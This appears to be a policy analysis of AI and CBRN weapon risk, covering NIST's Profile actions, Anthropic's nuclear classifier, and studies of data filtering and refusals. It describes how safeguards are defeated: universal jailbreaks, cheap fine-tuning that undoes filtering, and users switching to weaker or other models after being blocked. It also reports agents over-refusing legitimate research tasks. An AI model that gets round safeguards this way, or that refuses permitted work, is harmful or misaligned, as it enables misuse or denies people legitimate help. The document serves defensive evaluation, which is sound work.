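Of the four fields, only biology involves harm that can spread by itself. If each infected person infects two others, one case becomes more than two million after 20 rounds of infection. The harm from a chemical or radiological weapon depends much more on how much material the attacker releases. This difference supports putting biology first even if a biological attack is no more likely than a chemical one. But the argument applies only to agents that pass from person to person, and many biological agents do not.

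### Nuclear tests and Anthropic's classifier

Because of the secrecy, the most informative nuclear tests require government involvement. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the US Department of Energy agency responsible for nuclear weapons, began red-teaming Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reports that Anthropic believed this was the first use of a leading model in a top secret environment. Anthropic's 2025 post about nuclear safeguards describes the partnership but does not report what the red team found.

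OpenAI recruited nine experts in radiological and nuclear topics to question a version of its o1 model that had no refusal training. Like the GPT-4 red-teaming, this exercise had no comparison group.

The NNSA's work with Anthropic led to a safeguard, a classifier that labels conversations about nuclear topics as concerning or benign. Anthropic built it from a list of warning signs that the agency had judged safe to share outside the classified setting. The company could not show the government its users' conversations, so it tested the classifier on artificial prompts (more than 300, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*). The NNSA checked the results, and Anthropic refined the classifier and repeated the process.

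In preliminary testing, Anthropic reports, the classifier caught 94.8 percent of the concerning prompts and flagged none of the benign ones. Overall, 96.2 percent of its labels were correct. These figures also reveal the makeup of the test. If h is the share of concerning prompts, then

0.962 = 0.948 × h + 1 × (1 − h)

which gives h ≈ 0.73. Almost three quarters of the prompts were therefore concerning, and a test with 300 prompts would have had only about 80 benign ones. Zero false alarms in 80 is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3.6 percent.

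Almost all real conversations about nuclear topics are harmless, so even a classifier with a low false-positive rate can raise more false alarms than correct flags. Suppose 100 out of 100,000 such conversations are concerning and the classifier wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest. It would catch about 95 of the concerning conversations and raise 999 false alarms, so only about one flag in twelve would be correct.

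Anthropic saw false alarms after it began using the classifier on some of Claude's traffic. News from the Middle East led people to discuss nuclear weapons, and the classifier flagged some of those conversations. A second system, which reviews several flagged conversations together, classified them as harmless. The classifier also caught test prompts from Anthropic's red team, whose members did not know it was running. That result is encouraging, but Anthropic has not given detection or false-alarm rates for real traffic.

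The classifier shows what a government can contribute without publishing secrets. It identifies worrying conversations whether or not the model's answers would help anyone build a weapon, so it is not evidence about the size of the risk. It also offers no protection when someone runs an open-weight model without it.

### How company frameworks sort the hazards

Until April 2025, OpenAI tracked nuclear and radiological risks alongside chemical and biological ones. Under its current framework, it tracks only risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what older tools allow, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological capabilities to its "Research Categories", which do not meet all five criteria but need more study. It still trains its models to refuse high-risk questions about these weapons and tests whether they do.

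This seems reasonable for nuclear risk, which a private company can't measure well, but it is harder to defend for radiological risk. The obstacles that OpenAI lists mostly concern nuclear weapons, and it says only that its nuclear research informs its work on the "related but distinct" radiological risk. In Amazon's later trial, the model provided material uplift in only one of the four areas, radiological planning. That result comes from one model and one company's standard, but it is a reason not to postpone work on radiological risk until nuclear testing progresses.

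New laws have led OpenAI and Anthropic to group the four hazards together again in their compliance documents. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company complies with California and EU rules, has a CBRN category. OpenAI (2026) published it in May but still calls the older framework the foundation of its approach. An earlier version of Anthropic's policy set thresholds for "Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear (CBRN) weapons", and the company's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 still had a CBRN heading. By May 2026, Anthropic was revising a threshold for "novel chemical/biological weapons", but its separate framework for California's law covers all four hazards.

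| Document | Chemical and biological | Radiological and nuclear |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's own policy, 2025 | Tracked, with two thresholds | Research only, no thresholds |
| OpenAI's legal framework, 2026 | Three risk tiers | In the category, but not named in the tiers |
| Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 system card, 2026 | Two thresholds | No section of their own |
| Anthropic's legal framework | Covered | Covered |

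The two OpenAI documents also set different thresholds for harm. The company's own policy covers events that kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cost hundreds of billions of dollars. The legal framework includes any single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. A chemical or radiological attack could easily pass the lower threshold without coming near the higher one, so the choice of threshold partly determines which hazards look important.

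### One category or four

The reasons for grouping chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks together are largely practical. Whichever type of weapon a company is worried about, it needs someone in charge, a way to report incidents, and controls on who can use a model. Governments already organize their work this way. *AI Implications for Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Defense Policy and Programs* (Hersman, Blackwelder and Parachini, 2026) treats the four as one field of defense policy, with common questions about detection, deterrence and crisis management. Some hazards also belong to more than one type. For example, the treaties on chemical and biological weapons both cover toxins, which are poisons that living things make.

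A combined category can also prevent a neglected hazard from being left out. If NIST had listed nuclear weapons separately in 2024 and applied its evidence rule strictly, it might have dropped them because almost all the relevant evidence was secret, which would have been a poor reason to ignore weapons that can destroy a city.

The main argument for splitting the category, as the Johns Hopkins Center requested, is that evidence about one hazard is a poor guide to the others. A reader of section 2.1 could easily take "minimal assistance" as reassurance about all four. Combined scores can also mislead. Suppose a model improves radiological plans by 12 percent of the scale and the other three kinds by 3 percent each. The average gain is about 5 percent, which is below Amazon's 10 percent mark even though the radiological gain exceeds it.

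The remedies also differ. Screening DNA orders helps against viruses but not nuclear weapons, which need other safeguards, such as a list of nuclear warning signs. The NNSA can help with nuclear weapons and the OPCW with chemical ones. A company can't tell from the term "CBRN" alone which safeguard it needs or which organization to ask.

The arguments for a shared category are mostly about management, while those for separate categories are mostly about evidence and technical safeguards. NIST could address both by keeping the shared heading and describing the evidence for each hazard under it. OpenAI's legal framework already partly does this: it groups all four hazards under "CBRN", then explains why OpenAI concentrates on biological tests and can't fully study nuclear weapons outside a classified setting.

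## The 31 suggested actions

NIST also uses the single CBRN category to sort its advice. Section 2.1 describes the risk in less than a page, while section 3 spends more than 30 pages on what organizations can do about all twelve risks. It lists 212 suggested actions, 31 of which have the CBRN tag.

### How to read an action

In the label GV-1.3-003, "GV" stands for Govern, one of the parent framework's four functions. "1.3" is the Govern subcategory on how much risk management an organization needs, given its risk tolerance (the amount of risk it is ready to accept). "003" means the third action in that subcategory. The other functions have the prefixes MP (Map), MS (Measure) and MG (Manage). The numbers do not indicate importance, because NIST does not rank the actions.

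Each action has tags for the risks it addresses. Each subcategory also has a row of "AI Actor Tasks", which are kinds of work such as AI development or procurement. NIST warns that not every task in the row applies to every action in the subcategory.

Of the 31 actions, 13 belong to Govern, 4 to Map, 9 to Measure and 5 to Manage. The CBRN tag appears on 22 percent of Govern actions (13 of 58) but only 12 percent of the others (18 of 154), so the list is weighted toward policies and responsibilities. A company could complete at least eight of the 31 just by writing a policy, plan or other document.

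None of the 31 actions is only about CBRN weapons. Fourteen are also tagged for harmful bias, and only seven mention CBRN in their own text. The rest give general advice, and readers have to work out how it applies to weapons. The full text of GV-3.2-005, for example, is "Engage in threat modeling to anticipate potential risks from GAI systems."

NIST also words the tag differently on two actions, GV-1.3-007 and GV-4.1-002, where it reads "CBRN Information and Capability" instead of "CBRN Information or Capabilities". A search for the usual wording finds only 29 of the 31 actions, and one of the two it misses is about halting a dangerous system.

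### The actions by purpose

The table groups the actions by purpose. Its entries mention CBRN only where the action's own text does.

| Purpose | Action | What NIST suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation and release criteria | GV-1.2-002 | Set policies for evaluating risky capabilities and safeguards, before and after deployment, with internal and external testers |
| | GV-1.3-002 | Set minimum thresholds for deciding whether to deploy |
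| | GV-1.3-003 | Before developing highly capable models, plan how to test for CBRN and cyber misuse and how to respond |
| | GV-3.2-001 | Have independent evaluations, as thorough as the risks require |
| | GV-4.1-002 | Set procedures for measuring risk in context, with standard protocols and outside feedback |
| | MS-1.1-005 | Evaluate new ways of measuring CBRN and other risks while keeping models accurate |
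| | MS-2.3-004 | Use a purpose-built testing environment, such as NIST's Dioptra |
| Anticipating misuse | GV-1.3-001 | Consider nine factors, including malicious use, when defining risk tiers |
| | GV-1.3-004 | Ask stakeholder communities which uses are unacceptable |
| | GV-1.3-006 | Reconsider risk tolerance to account for unacceptable risks |
| | GV-1.4-002 | Have clear acceptable use policies that address illegal use |
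| | GV-3.2-005 | Model threats |
| | MP-1.1-004 | Document foreseeable illegal uses that exceed the organization's risk tolerance |
| | MP-4.1-008 | Reassess risks when adapting a model to a new field, and detect use in new fields |
| Stopping | GV-1.3-007 | Plan how to halt development or deployment |
| | MG-3.2-009 | Retire or retrain pre-trained models that fall outside set limits |
| People | GV-2.1-004 | Involve national security professionals where a system may threaten national security |
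| | GV-2.1-005 | Protect whistleblowers |
| Red-teaming and outside feedback | MP-5.1-004 | Prioritize feedback exercises by estimated risk |
| | MS-1.1-004 | Develop metrics for evaluating those exercises |
| | MS-1.1-008 | Work out where red-teaming and similar exercises would help most |
| | MS-1.3-001 | Define which groups to gather feedback from |
| | MS-1.3-002 | Carry out evaluations, red-teaming and impact assessments with suitable people |
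| Training data | MP-4.1-005 | Set policies for collecting and keeping data that take account of CBRN information |
| | MS-2.6-002 | Assess how much CBRN information and other harmful material the training data contain |
| | MG-3.1-004 | Take reasonable measures to find CBRN information in training data and, where appropriate, remove it |
| Outputs and safeguards | MS-2.6-006 | Verify that systems properly handle malicious queries, including about creating weapons |
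| | MS-2.6-007 | Regularly evaluate whether people could get around the safeguards |
| | MG-2.2-001 | Compare outputs with the organization's risk tolerance and guidelines |
| | MG-2.2-005 | Analyze outputs for CBRN-related and other harmful content |
| Monitoring | MG-4.1-002 | Monitor systems after deployment for CBRN and other risks, and check that the monitoring works |

The evaluation actions are among the most useful, because a developer that followed all seven would test both the model and its safeguards, more than once, with outside help. But their wording doesn't fit CBRN risk well. In GV-1.3-002, NIST suggests "minimum thresholds for performance or assurance criteria". A minimum makes sense for a safeguard, which should block at least a certain share of dangerous requests, but a company needs to set a maximum for a model's dangerous abilities.

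Dioptra, the only testing tool that NIST names in these actions, is also a poor fit. NIST released this free software to measure how much a model's performance drops under attack, for instance after someone plants false examples in its training data. The danger with CBRN weapons is that a model gives effective help to someone seeking one, and Dioptra wasn't built to measure that.

In an appendix, NIST warns that current testing before deployment may be inadequate, and that results from benchmarks and computer-only tests may not carry over to real conditions. The laboratory trial of novices later illustrated this problem. But NIST does not repeat the warning in the actions, so someone who reads only the tables could think that a benchmark score is enough.

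The Profile's advice on stopping covers more cases than its parent framework's, but it is less demanding. In the 2023 framework, NIST wrote that developers should safely stop where catastrophic risks are present. The Profile's GV-1.3-006 covers a wider set of cases, including any in which "large-scale risks could occur". Because "could" does not require proof, this wording is closer to the precautionary rule that developers adopted in 2025 than to section 2.1. But NIST now suggests only that organizations reconsider their risk tolerance and "devise a plan" to halt, so a company that has a plan and never uses it has still followed the advice.

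The whistleblower action sets a surprisingly high standard for reports of risk. NIST suggests protecting people who report, "based on reasonable belief", that their organization is breaking the law, has caused harm, or poses a "specific and empirically well-substantiated" risk to public safety. Developers have said they could not rule out that certain models would help novices build weapons. An employee who reported that such a model lacked safeguards might be right to worry, but would struggle to call the risk well substantiated. The "reasonable belief" wording lowers the standard a little, since the employee does not have to be correct.

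All five actions on red-teaming and outside feedback also have the harmful bias tag, and some of the wording suits bias testing better than weapons testing. For example, in MS-1.3-002 NIST suggests involving people who have expertise or represent the populations "associated with the context of use". That works well for testing whether a chatbot treats patients of different backgrounds equally. In a weapons test, the relevant population is attackers, so a developer has to find experts or novices to stand in for them.

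The phrase "structured public feedback" in some of these actions is also misleading. NIST uses it to cover consulting affected people, red-teaming, and field testing, which includes "structured, randomized experiments". A red team can consist of experts, members of the public, a mix of the two, or people working with an AI system. A trial that gives a language model to a randomly chosen half of its participants could therefore count as public feedback, although NIST never says so or tells developers that CBRN risk calls for such a trial.

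### What a leading developer would do

Suppose a company is about to train a successor to its best language model. GV-1.3-003 calls for a test plan and a response policy before development begins. To write them, the company would model the threats, such as a novice trying to reproduce a known pathogen or a state program trying to design a new one. It would consult national security professionals, who know things about nuclear weapons that its staff can't. It would decide who has the authority to halt the project. Its data team would look for CBRN information in the training data and remove some of it.

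Once the model exists, specialists would question it and try to get past its safeguards. An outside group would run its own evaluation. Managers would then compare the results with thresholds chosen earlier and decide whether to release the model. After release, the company would watch for misuse and keep testing the safeguards. If a customer adapted the model for drug discovery, the company would reassess the risk, because its earlier assumptions may not hold in a new field.

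This is a sensible program, and most of it resembles what the largest developers now say they do. But the Profile doesn't help the company with the most difficult decisions. Suppose two developers each find that their model raises the share of novices who write a workable plan from 10 to 25 percent. One had decided to tolerate a rise of 10 percentage points and the other 20. Both have followed GV-1.3-002, but the first withholds its model and the second releases it.

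A third developer might question the model without recruiting any novices and compare its score with an expert's. This developer would also have followed the advice, because none of the 31 actions mentions uplift or a comparison with the internet. The omission is strange because Section 2.1 relies on that comparison. NIST addressed uplift evaluation in the draft it opened for comment in November 2026, more than two years after the Profile.

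The two stopping actions also depend on the company still controlling the model. It can retire a model that runs on its own servers, but it can't recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it, so the halt has to come before release. NIST says elsewhere in the Profile that risks vary with the "availability of model weights", but it doesn't distinguish open-weight models from others in any of the 31 actions.

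### What a hospital would do

Suppose a hospital wants to offer patients a chatbot that runs on another company's model and answers questions about appointments and medicines. NIST notes that actions relevant to developers may not be relevant to deployers, the organizations that put a system to use, and lets each organization decide which apply. The hospital can quickly rule out five of the 31 actions because it does not develop highly capable models, invent ways to measure risk, or have access to the model's training data.

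The AI Actor Tasks make this less clear than it should be. NIST doesn't list AI development for any of the three training-data actions (MS-2.6-002, MG-3.1-004 and MP-4.1-005). It does list AI deployment for MS-2.6-002 and MG-3.1-004, which concern CBRN information in the data. The developer might count as one of the "third-party entities" listed for MG-3.1-004 and MP-4.1-005, but the row for MS-2.6-002 doesn't include them. If the hospital took that row literally, it would try to inspect data it has never seen, while the company that collected the data could think the task belonged to somebody else.

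Most of the remaining actions need little work. The hospital can forbid illegal use in its terms, record that someone might ask the chatbot about weapons, and test that it declines. It can also choose who can switch the chatbot off and agree with the vendor on who monitors it for misuse. The hospital can skip GV-2.1-004 because an appointment chatbot is unlikely to threaten national security.

A light effort is reasonable because the hospital's chatbot poses so little marginal risk. If anyone can use the same model elsewhere with the same safeguards, the marginal risk is close to zero. This is true even of an open-weight model with weak safeguards, because an attacker could download a copy instead of using the hospital's website. The marginal risk could be larger if the vendor had relaxed its biology safeguards for medical customers, or if a research department connected the model to laboratory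 data or a design tool. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) warns more generally that deployers may not realize their uses carry different risks from those the developer had in mind.

Action MG-2.2-005, which suggests analyzing outputs for "CBRN-related" content, could create a lot of pointless work. A hospital's chatbot, for example, will often discuss radiotherapy, poisoning and infectious disease. If it has 20,000 conversations a month and 5 percent touch on these subjects, staff would have 1,000 to review, or about 50 each working day, and probably none would involve an attacker.

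Three actions without the CBRN tag would be more useful to the hospital. In MG-3.1-005, NIST suggests reading the system cards of third-party models, where developers now report their CBRN tests. GV-6.1-009 covers checks on vendors before buying, and GV-6.1-006 covers contract clauses that allow the buyer to evaluate a vendor's processes. A hospital that looked only for the CBRN tag would miss these actions and find advice about training data it can't see.

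Even with those documents, some hospitals would struggle. The law firm DLA Piper (2024) observed that the Profile's actions may require experience in organizational governance, AI system design and testing. The division of responsibilities between vendor and hospital is also unsettled. NIST held a workshop on managing AI incidents in May 2026, and its *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists clarifying the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users among the areas for future work.

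### Relevant actions without the tag

The vendor checks are not the only relevant actions that lack the tag. These nine seem to be the most important for CBRN risk:

| Action | What NIST suggests | Tags |
|---|---|---|
| MG-1.3-001 | Consider releasing a model in stages | Information security |
| MG-3.2-005 | Filter harmful, illegal or violent content | Information integrity; harmful bias; dangerous content; obscene content |
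| MS-2.7-001 | Apply security measures against threats such as theft of model weights | Data privacy; information integrity; information security; value chain |
| MS-2.7-008 | Verify that fine-tuning does not weaken safeguards | Information integrity; information security; dangerous content |
| MG-2.4-004 | Set criteria for deactivating a system | Information security |
| MG-4.3-002 | Record errors, near misses and negative impacts | Confabulation; information integrity |
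| MG-3.1-005 | Review the system cards of third-party models | Information integrity; information security; value chain |
| MS-1.1-009 | Document risks that nobody can measure numerically, and explain why | Information integrity |
| MS-2.5-001 | Avoid drawing broad conclusions from narrow or anecdotal tests | Human-AI configuration; confabulation |

Protecting a model's weights matters for CBRN risk because a thief could remove the safeguards and use the model in private. Fine-tuning (further training) can also remove safeguards, as the altered version of Llama 2 showed. A staged release would let a company watch how a few customers use the model before releasing it to everyone.

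The action on content filters, MG-3.2-005, has no CBRN tag, which looks like an oversight. In the Profile's discussion of violent content, NIST says that systems restrict certain outputs, that people can sometimes get around the restrictions, and that this is "also relevant to CBRN Information or Capabilities".

The last two actions in the table apply to recurring problems with CBRN evidence. A private company can't properly measure nuclear risk, so under MS-1.1-009 it should document the risk and explain why it can't be measured. The text of that action refers to "all GAI risks", although it has only one tag. MS-2.5-001 closely fits the demonstrations that had no comparison group.

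None of the Profile's actions on reporting or responding to incidents has the CBRN tag. A company that followed only the 31 tagged actions would monitor for misuse, but would find no suggestion about what to record or whom to tell if it found any. The definition of an AI incident in the Profile's appendix would not help much, because it requires some harm. A refused request for help with a weapon causes none, though other developers would want to know about it. MG-4.3-002 covers near misses, but it also lacks the tag.

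One likely reason for these gaps is that the suggested actions mainly address four subjects, which NIST says were the only ones its public working group considered: governance, testing before deployment, incident disclosure and content provenance. Provenance, the origin and history of content, matters for deepfakes but hardly at all for weapons. More than 30 of the 212 actions mention provenance, and seven mention CBRN.

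The harm from the missing tags depends on how people use the Profile. A large developer that works through all 212 actions will reach the ones about model weights anyway. A developer that reads everything tagged "CBRN" or "Information Security" will find five of the nine actions above. But a smaller company may well read only the actions tagged with the risk it is worried about, and NIST encourages this by describing the tags as links between actions and "relevant GAI risks".

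### Missing subjects and definitions

Some subjects are missing from all 212 actions, so correcting the tags would not be enough. Section 2.1 has a paragraph on design tools, but no action mentions them. The closest, MP-4.1-008, is about adapting a model to a new field, so it would not cover a laboratory that built a design tool from scratch.

Section 2.1 also recommends monitoring whether AI systems have access to "relevant data and tools". The closest of the 31 actions is GV-1.3-001, which lists a system's dependencies on other IT or data systems as one of nine factors for defining risk tiers. This gap has become more serious since 2024 because language models can now operate design tools themselves.

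NIST does not define "CBRN information" either. Section 2 defines the risk using the phrase "materially nefarious information", while the actions refer to "CBRN information", "inappropriate CBRN information" and "CBRN-related" content. A company could say it had taken the "reasonable measures" in MG-3.1-004 if it removed everything related to these subjects from its training data, including medical textbooks and histories of the Cold War. It could say the same if it removed only working instructions for weapons, which might be almost nothing. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2024) had complained that the draft definition was too broad, and the problem is worse in the actions because they leave out "materially nefarious".

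GV-1.3-003, one of the few actions written specifically for CBRN and cyber risks, probably contains a drafting error. NIST suggests evaluating "whether the model may misuse CBRN information or capabilities", as if the model were the attacker, but elsewhere in the Profile it classifies CBRN risk as misuse by humans. The two readings require different tests. To test for human misuse, a developer gives people the model and measures what they can do with it. To test for misuse by the model itself, the developer gives it tools and a task and watches whether it does something dangerous that nobody asked for. The second test makes more sense now that models act as agents than it did in July 2024, but a company that ran only that test would miss the risk described in section 2.1.

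### The case for leaving it open

NIST has a good reply to part of this criticism, because the Profile is voluntary, applies to every industry and leaves risk tolerance to the user. According to NIST's *Appendix D*, a list of the parent framework's intended attributes, the framework should offer a catalog of outcomes and approaches instead of "one-size-fits-all requirements". In GovCIO Media's *NIST Says Risk Management is Central to Generative AI Adoption*, Chloe Autio, whom NIST credits as a contributor to the Profile, described it as voluntary, adaptable and flexible. She added that some organizations may use it only to think about risks they had not considered, while others work through the detailed actions.

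This flexibility is useful because a fixed requirement to test for uplift would make sense for a leading developer but would be a waste of money for a hospital whose chatbot answers questions about appointments. In 2024, NIST would have had very little evidence for any number it chose. It was also preparing AI 800-1 for leading developers.

The profile's flexibility doesn't explain its missing tags or undefined terms. A voluntary document can still use one name for each risk and define "CBRN information". Clear terms would even make the profile more flexible, because a company could more easily see which actions it can ignore.

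The argument is also weaker for risk tolerance than it first appears. NIST defines risk tolerance as an organization's "readiness to bear the risk" in order to achieve its objectives. With most business risks, the organization that accepts the risk also suffers much of the loss. With a pandemic, nearly all of the loss would fall on other people. If a company considers only its own interests, it will release a model when

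B > s × H

where B is the company's benefit, H is the expected harm to everyone and s is the share of that harm the company would bear. Suppose the benefit is $3 billion, the expected harm is $20 billion and the company would bear a tenth of it. The company compares $3 billion with $2 billion and releases the model, although the expected harm is almost seven times its benefit. Unless the model is worth at least $17 billion to everyone else, society is worse off.

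Real companies do not always reason like this, and several have added safeguards at some cost to themselves. But a company's own risk tolerance is a poor guide to how much pandemic risk other people should accept. NIST partly concedes this in the parent framework. It writes that until someone settles how to specify risk tolerances, a risk management framework may in some contexts be "not yet readily applicable". It also says that policy makers can influence risk tolerances, and that organizations should follow any existing rules on them. The Profile could therefore stay voluntary and flexible while lawmakers or regulators set the limit for CBRN risk.

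## Evidence on whether the suggested actions reduce the risk

A limit on CBRN risk is useful only if companies have measures that keep the risk below it. NIST's Profile gives no evidence that its suggested actions keep risk below such a limit. Researchers have since tested several of the main actions, mostly in 2025 and 2026, but they measured exam scores, refused questions and the time it takes to defeat a safeguard. No randomized trial seems to have compared novices using a safeguarded model with novices using the same model without safeguards. Gopal and colleagues' 2023 exercise with two versions of Llama 2 came closest.

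How well a measure works also depends on whether the developer keeps the model on its own servers:

| Measure | Closest action | What happens once anyone can download the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering training data | MG-3.1-004 | It stays in place, but further training can undo it |
| Training a model to refuse | MS-2.6-006 | Further training removes it quickly |
| Classifiers that check questions and answers | MS-2.6-006 and MS-2.6-007 | Users can run the model without them |
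| Monitoring use and banning accounts | MG-4.1-002 | The developer no longer sees how people use the model |
| Outside evaluation | GV-3.2-001 | It can inform the release decision but can't reverse it |

### Filtering the training data

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether removing text about dangerous biology from a language model's training data prevents the model from learning about it. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on unfiltered text and some on filtered text. The strictest filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list, which was 8 to 9 percent of the documents. A milder version used a small classifier to keep some of the harmless documents that the strictest filter removed. Filtering added less than 1 percent to the total computation.

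The researchers then gave the models questions about biology that is related to weapons but fairly harmless in itself. Always picking the longest answer gets 46 percent of the original multiple-choice questions right, so they dropped questions that other models could answer correctly from the options alone. They also used a second format that never shows the model the options side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance in that format.

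Filtering had no apparent effect on scores in general knowledge, common sense or basic biology. But the researchers left virology and medical genomics out of these tests of harmless knowledge because both overlap with the filtered material, so the results don't show whether filtering makes a model less useful to virologists.

The filtered models also resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 305 million tokens (word fragments) of the kind of text that had been filtered out. Safeguards that developers add after training usually fail within several hundred steps. One of these, circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal processing of dangerous topics, quickly stopped working even when the researchers trained the model further on ordinary Wikipedia text.

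Ten thousand training steps are still cheap to run. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that someone with suitable data could reverse the filtering for less than $100. O'Brien and colleagues had conceded that the computing required would not stop an attacker for long, but suggested that the need for data might. The question set and texts O'Brien's team used had cost their creators more than $200,000, and truly dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble. Data is a plausible obstacle for a novice, but less so for a state program, which may already have the material.

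A bigger limitation is that filtered models performed well when the researchers gave them a scientific abstract containing the answer. Models can now find such texts themselves by searching the web. O'Brien and colleagues reply that the model would add little, because a person could use the same search tool directly. But the trial by Zhang and colleagues gave weak evidence that models help novices partly by finding the right text, which a filtered model with a search tool could still do.

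Circuit breaking stopped models from using the abstracts, so the two methods complement each other. But no defense or combination of defenses in the study held up when a model was trained further and then given a question along with its answer.

### What developers have filtered

Anthropic ran a similar experiment on CBRN information in general. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, report that filtering cut performance on hazardous questions by 33 percent. Accuracy actually fell from 33.7 to 30.8 percent. Since guessing gets 25 percent, the calculation is

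(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) = 0.33

The unfiltered model scored only slightly better than guessing, so there was little for filtering to remove, and the filtered model kept two thirds of that small advantage. Harmless abilities did not drop significantly. Chen and colleagues did not test whether further training would restore the lost ability.

They also found that the classifier that did best on artificial documents made the results worse when they added it as a second filter on real training data. A company that follows MG-3.1-004 should therefore test the finished model as well as the filter.

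Outsiders know little about how training data is filtered for commercial models. Fortune (2025) quotes OpenAI as saying it filtered "hazardous biosecurity knowledge" from the training data of its open-weight model. Stella Biderman, a co-author of *Deep Ignorance*, told the magazine that the large companies are "incredibly secretive" about this work. O'Brien and colleagues found that no developer had said precisely what it removed, how much, or how well the removal worked.

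Filtering can also make refusal training harder. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, cite studies in which models that had seen less unwanted content were harder to teach to refuse correctly. They also note that dropping whole documents throws away good text.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, went further than leaving data out and actively suppressed a subject during training, using medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in. Undoing this took more than 20 times as much further training as undoing filtering alone. That is a large improvement, but it would raise the cost only from $50 to roughly $1,000.

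Anthropic has tested a method that stores knowledge of each dual-use subject in its own removable module, in models of up to 5 billion parameters. Deleting a module worked about as well as never training on the subject, and the knowledge was about as hard to recover. The main advantage is that one training run could produce a version for the public and another for vetted researchers.

### Viral data in biological models

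Developers of biological models have also filtered their training data. Evo 2's developers left out viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes humans, other animals and plants. ESM3-open's developers left out many viral proteins from the data for their protein model. The retraining of the first Evo, which the Johns Hopkins Center had reported to NIST, did not show how much such filtering achieves.

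Maiwald and colleagues, including researchers from the UK AI Security Institute and SecureBio, tested the effect of filtering out viral data by training protein models of five sizes with and without it. Filtering made the models worse at predicting viral proteins and the effects of mutations in them, but hardly changed their performance on other proteins. The gap between filtered and unfiltered models on viral proteins grew with model size, which is encouraging because developers keep building larger models. In the largest model, the virus family on which the unfiltered models performed best accounted for more than three quarters of the drop in performance on one measure, so an average can hide families for which filtering had little effect.

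Further training on the missing proteins restored nearly all of the lost performance and cost at most about $80, even for the largest model. Most of the relevant sequences are public, so there is little of the data bottleneck that O'Brien and colleagues hoped for. Maiwald and colleagues conclude that filtering is not a robust safeguard by itself, and that society may also need to control access to the models or the data. Controlling the data could work, because their models learned little about one viral family from the others. But this would go much further than anything NIST suggests, and would affect every laboratory that uses the public sequence databases.

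### Refusals and classifiers

A developer that keeps its model on its own servers can also check what people ask and what the model answers. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* describes a test of such checks that uses 542 questions written by experts. Models should refuse 398 of the questions, at least when members of the general public ask them, and answer the other 144. The test is unrelated to RAND's method of the same name, which rates design tools.

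Across 52 models, refusal rates for dangerous questions ranged from under 10 percent to almost 100 percent. Nearly all the models answered nearly all the harmless questions, and the lowest rate was 75 percent. Most of the wrong refusals were of harmless questions close to a dangerous subject. A model can therefore refuse most openly dangerous questions without refusing biology questions in general.

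The results also changed within three months. Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusals of dangerous questions rose by almost 30 percent after Google added a filter, with no increase in wrong refusals, while GPT-5.5 Pro and Grok 4.20 got worse. This supports evaluating systems regularly, as MS-2.6-007 suggests, because test results from the day of release may soon be out of date.

Dangerous requests are harder to recognize when they look like ordinary research. LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* tests AI agents on 61 legitimate research tasks and 46 fictional ones that conceal a hazard. Across 16 combinations of model and software, refusal rates ranged from 7 to 74 percent on the legitimate tasks and from 1 to 62 percent on the hazardous ones. Many combinations refused legitimate tasks at least as often as hazardous ones.

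One way to see how bad this is:

value of a refusal as evidence = share of harmful requests refused / share of legitimate requests refused

The score is the share of harmful requests a system refuses divided by the share of legitimate requests it refuses. A system that refuses 95 percent of harmful requests and 5 percent of legitimate ones scores 19, so a refused request is much more likely to be harmful than a typical one. A system that refuses 40 percent of each scores 1, and its refusals don't help identify dangerous users. Most refusals in LatchBio's test came from filters that acted before the agent began reasoning about the task. These filters may respond to a request's subject rather than its purpose. Models that could reason about the task showed some promise of identifying more of the real hazards.

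Neither test measures how well safeguards hold up against people who try to defeat them. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) does test this. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, says AISI's experts found a universal jailbreak in every system they tested. A universal jailbreak is a technique that overrides safeguards across many kinds of harmful request. But finding one for biological misuse took 40 times as long for one model as for another released six months earlier. The UK government says the time rose from minutes to several hours.

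That is real progress, but the evidence comes from comparing two models, and protection still varies between companies. Several hours of expert work is also little compared with the rest of a weapons project. The delay matters more when the attacker is a novice, who would need longer, or when the company watches for repeated attempts and so has more time to catch the attacker. But if somebody publishes a working technique, the next person may be able to use it immediately.

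Strong safeguards on one model also achieve less if an attacker can use another. The best open-weight model in SecureBio's test refused fewer than half of the dangerous questions, and SecureBio estimates that open-weight models are only about four months behind closed ones in capability. On that estimate, safeguards on a closed model mostly delay misuse by a few months. The delay can still help if governments and companies use it to work on other defenses, such as DNA-order screening.

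### Misuse that developers have seen

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) is the most detailed public account of biological misuse relevant to monitoring after release (MG-4.1-002). It describes five cases, all involving working scientists. Anthropic does not claim that any of the scientists intended harm.

In one case, a classifier blocked requests for help with a grant application for work to make a virus spread more easily and evade immunity. The investigation that followed uncovered a platform that resold Claude access to dozens of researchers in countries where Anthropic does not offer its models. Anthropic banned the accounts and informed the authorities and other AI companies, but the operator was back within days. The platform also used other companies' models for requests that Claude would refuse, so blocking the requests to Claude may have done little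 to slow the research.

Another researcher spent weeks planning work on a dangerous animal virus. Classifiers blocked this subject on Anthropic's stronger models, so the researcher used its weakest ones, and Anthropic judged that they gave mostly clerical help. This is the best evidence in the five cases that a safeguard reduced uplift, though it depends on the company's own estimate.

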